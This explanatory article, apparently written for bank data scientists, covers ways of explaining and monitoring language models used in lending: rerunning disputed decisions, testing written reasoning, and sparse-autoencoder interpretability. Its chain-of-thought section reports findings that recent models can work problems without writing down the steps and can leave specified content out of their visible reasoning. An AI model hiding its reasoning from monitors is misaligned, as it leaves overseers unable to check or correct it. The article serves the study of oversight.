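The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A system could be highly monitorable by that definition even if nobody knew why it made individual decisions.

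When asked why it refused, a language model generates more text, which may have no connection with the calculation that led to the refusal. A bank can test this by giving the model a refusal that an employee wrote and asking the model to justify it as its own. If the answer is as convincing as the model's explanations of its real refusals, a convincing explanation is poor evidence of why the model refused.

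The data scientist can learn more from the log by using it to test whether the bank statement affected the decision. She can restore the assistant's inputs, remove the statement and run the decision again. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so she should run each version several times. If the assistant refuses in 18 of 20 runs with the statement and 17 of 20 without it, the statement made little difference, even if the draft letter cites it.

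Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, call this kind of test behavioural interpretability. One version compares two inputs that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's sex. Such tests work on closed models but reveal little about their internal structure. *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting US comptroller of the currency, wants banks and regulators to focus more on decisions when they try to explain language models. Rerunning a disputed decision seems consistent with that.

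### Whether visible reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more promising than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses each word it has written as input for the next, so the text can be part of the calculation. Whether it is depends on how much the model can work out without writing it down and how far it can control what it writes.

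Recent models have become better at both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

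The second result is a change from March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) found that leading models had little control over their chains of thought, and treated that as reassuring.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined what affects how well a model can be monitored through its written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could also do more without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's design also increased this ability. Training with rewards, or on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor in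 this way.

None of this proves that the written reasoning is false. Someone who can do a sum in her head may still do it on paper and rely on what she wrote. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more than smaller models do. This is compatible with the AISI result, which concerns what models can do without written steps, not how they use the steps they write.

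The ability matters to a lender, though, because deciding on one loan application probably takes much less work than a 40-minute mathematics problem, and a current model may be able to do it without writing anything down. The model's visible reasoning could still be accurate, but the task is no longer hard enough to guarantee that.

Developers may be able to train models to produce reasoning that is easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, and in others whose reasoning had not. The researchers also found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. The reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful, though, because text can predict an answer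 without having caused it. A bank that rents a closed model would have to rely on the vendor to add this training.

A data scientist can treat a language model's visible reasoning as a hypothesis. If a missed payment appears there as the reason for a decision, she can remove the missed payment and run the case again to see whether the decision changes.

### Looking inside an open model

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does, so anyone who runs one of these models can examine its internal calculations. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (October 2026), Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interview the two Barclays analysts about using this approach to monitor AI. The analysts' 2025 paper describes their experiments on small open models, mainly GPT-2 and Google's Gemma.

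A single neuron in these networks often responds to several unrelated ideas, so its activity is hard to interpret. Tatsat and Shater used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In its basic form:

h = ReLU(Wx + b),  x′ = Dh,  loss = ‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

Here x is the layer's activity and h is the longer list, which had 16,384 entries in one of the Gemma experiments. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b and D are numbers learned in training. The first part of the loss measures the error when the autoencoder rebuilds x from h. The second part penalises large entries in h, with strength α, so that only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each entry then represents one idea. Another language model labels each entry from the passages that activate it most, for example as "financial news related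 to the stock market".

One experiment tried to reduce made-up answers about finance. The system divided the combined activity of two finance-related entries by the total activity. If the share was below 20%, a threshold chosen for illustration, the system searched a database of official filings before answering. When asked for the deadline for a US company's Form 8-K, the model first answered four business days without citing a source. After the search, it gave the same general deadline with more detail and a citation.

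The example therefore shows the system adding a source more than correcting an error. Low activity in the finance entries suggests that the model isn't representing much about finance, which is a sensible reason to look something up. But the model can still be thoroughly wrong when those entries are very active.

Another experiment flagged biased language in loan files by measuring what share of the active entries were ones chosen to detect bias. This bias ratio was 0.41 for the sentence "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan", but it was still 0.25 for an apparently neutral sentence about income and debt. The paper shows five sentences, too few to tell how well the method would work on real files.

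The strongest experiment changed the model's internal activity instead of only observing it. When the analysts amplified an entry labelled as credit risk, the model correctly classified 953 "very positive" company statements, up from 654. This is evidence that the entry affects the output. To show that the label is right, they would also need to amplify unrelated entries and find that this helped less.

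*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such comparisons matter. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Sparse autoencoders, feature attribution and other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. Specialists also disagree about whether most neurons are readable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now thinks they are, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

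For most banks, the more immediate obstacle is access. *Beyond the black box* (Bochman, 2026) contains notes on an April talk in which Tatsat described the field as still at an early stage and its methods as more practical for open models than for closed commercial ones.

A language model's internal signals can be useful even if they don't explain anything. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), Latent Space's notes to a podcast with Goodfire, describes how the Japanese company Rakuten uses them to detect personal data before text goes to outside suppliers. This is the vendor's own account, but a detector like this can be judged by how many names and addresses it misses, whether or not people agree on what its internal features mean.

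### Using a language model to build a readable one

A language model can also help a data scientist build a simpler model, such as a scorecard. It might write the code or suggest cut-offs. Once she has checked the result, the scorecard runs without the language model, so every part of the finished model is readable.

Alternatively, the language model can stay in the system and turn text into columns of data. Tatsat and Shater fed financial headlines to a Gemma model, recorded which entries of its sparse autoencoder were active, and trained a decision tree on those entries to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. According to Bochman, they used about ten years of headlines and 200 entries. The tree relied heavily on entries for financial terms and stock ticker symbols, and also used entries for place names. The paper's text gives no accuracy score for the tree, so the experiment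 doesn't show how well this approach predicts. Being able to read the tree still has some value, because there is no obvious reason why a ticker symbol in a headline should predict a rising price, and a reader can notice that and question it.

A lender could create columns that are easier to check by having the language model answer three fixed questions about each applicant's letter, such as whether it mentions losing a job. A scorecard would then give points for the answers. The company that monitored drivers for drowsiness similarly combined black-box networks with a simple model.

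Only the scorecard is readable in this design. If the language model gets each answer right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all three answers are right for 0.95³, or about 86%, of applicants. About one applicant in seven would have at least one wrong answer, which the scorecard would count as usual, but a loan officer can find the mistake by reading the letter.
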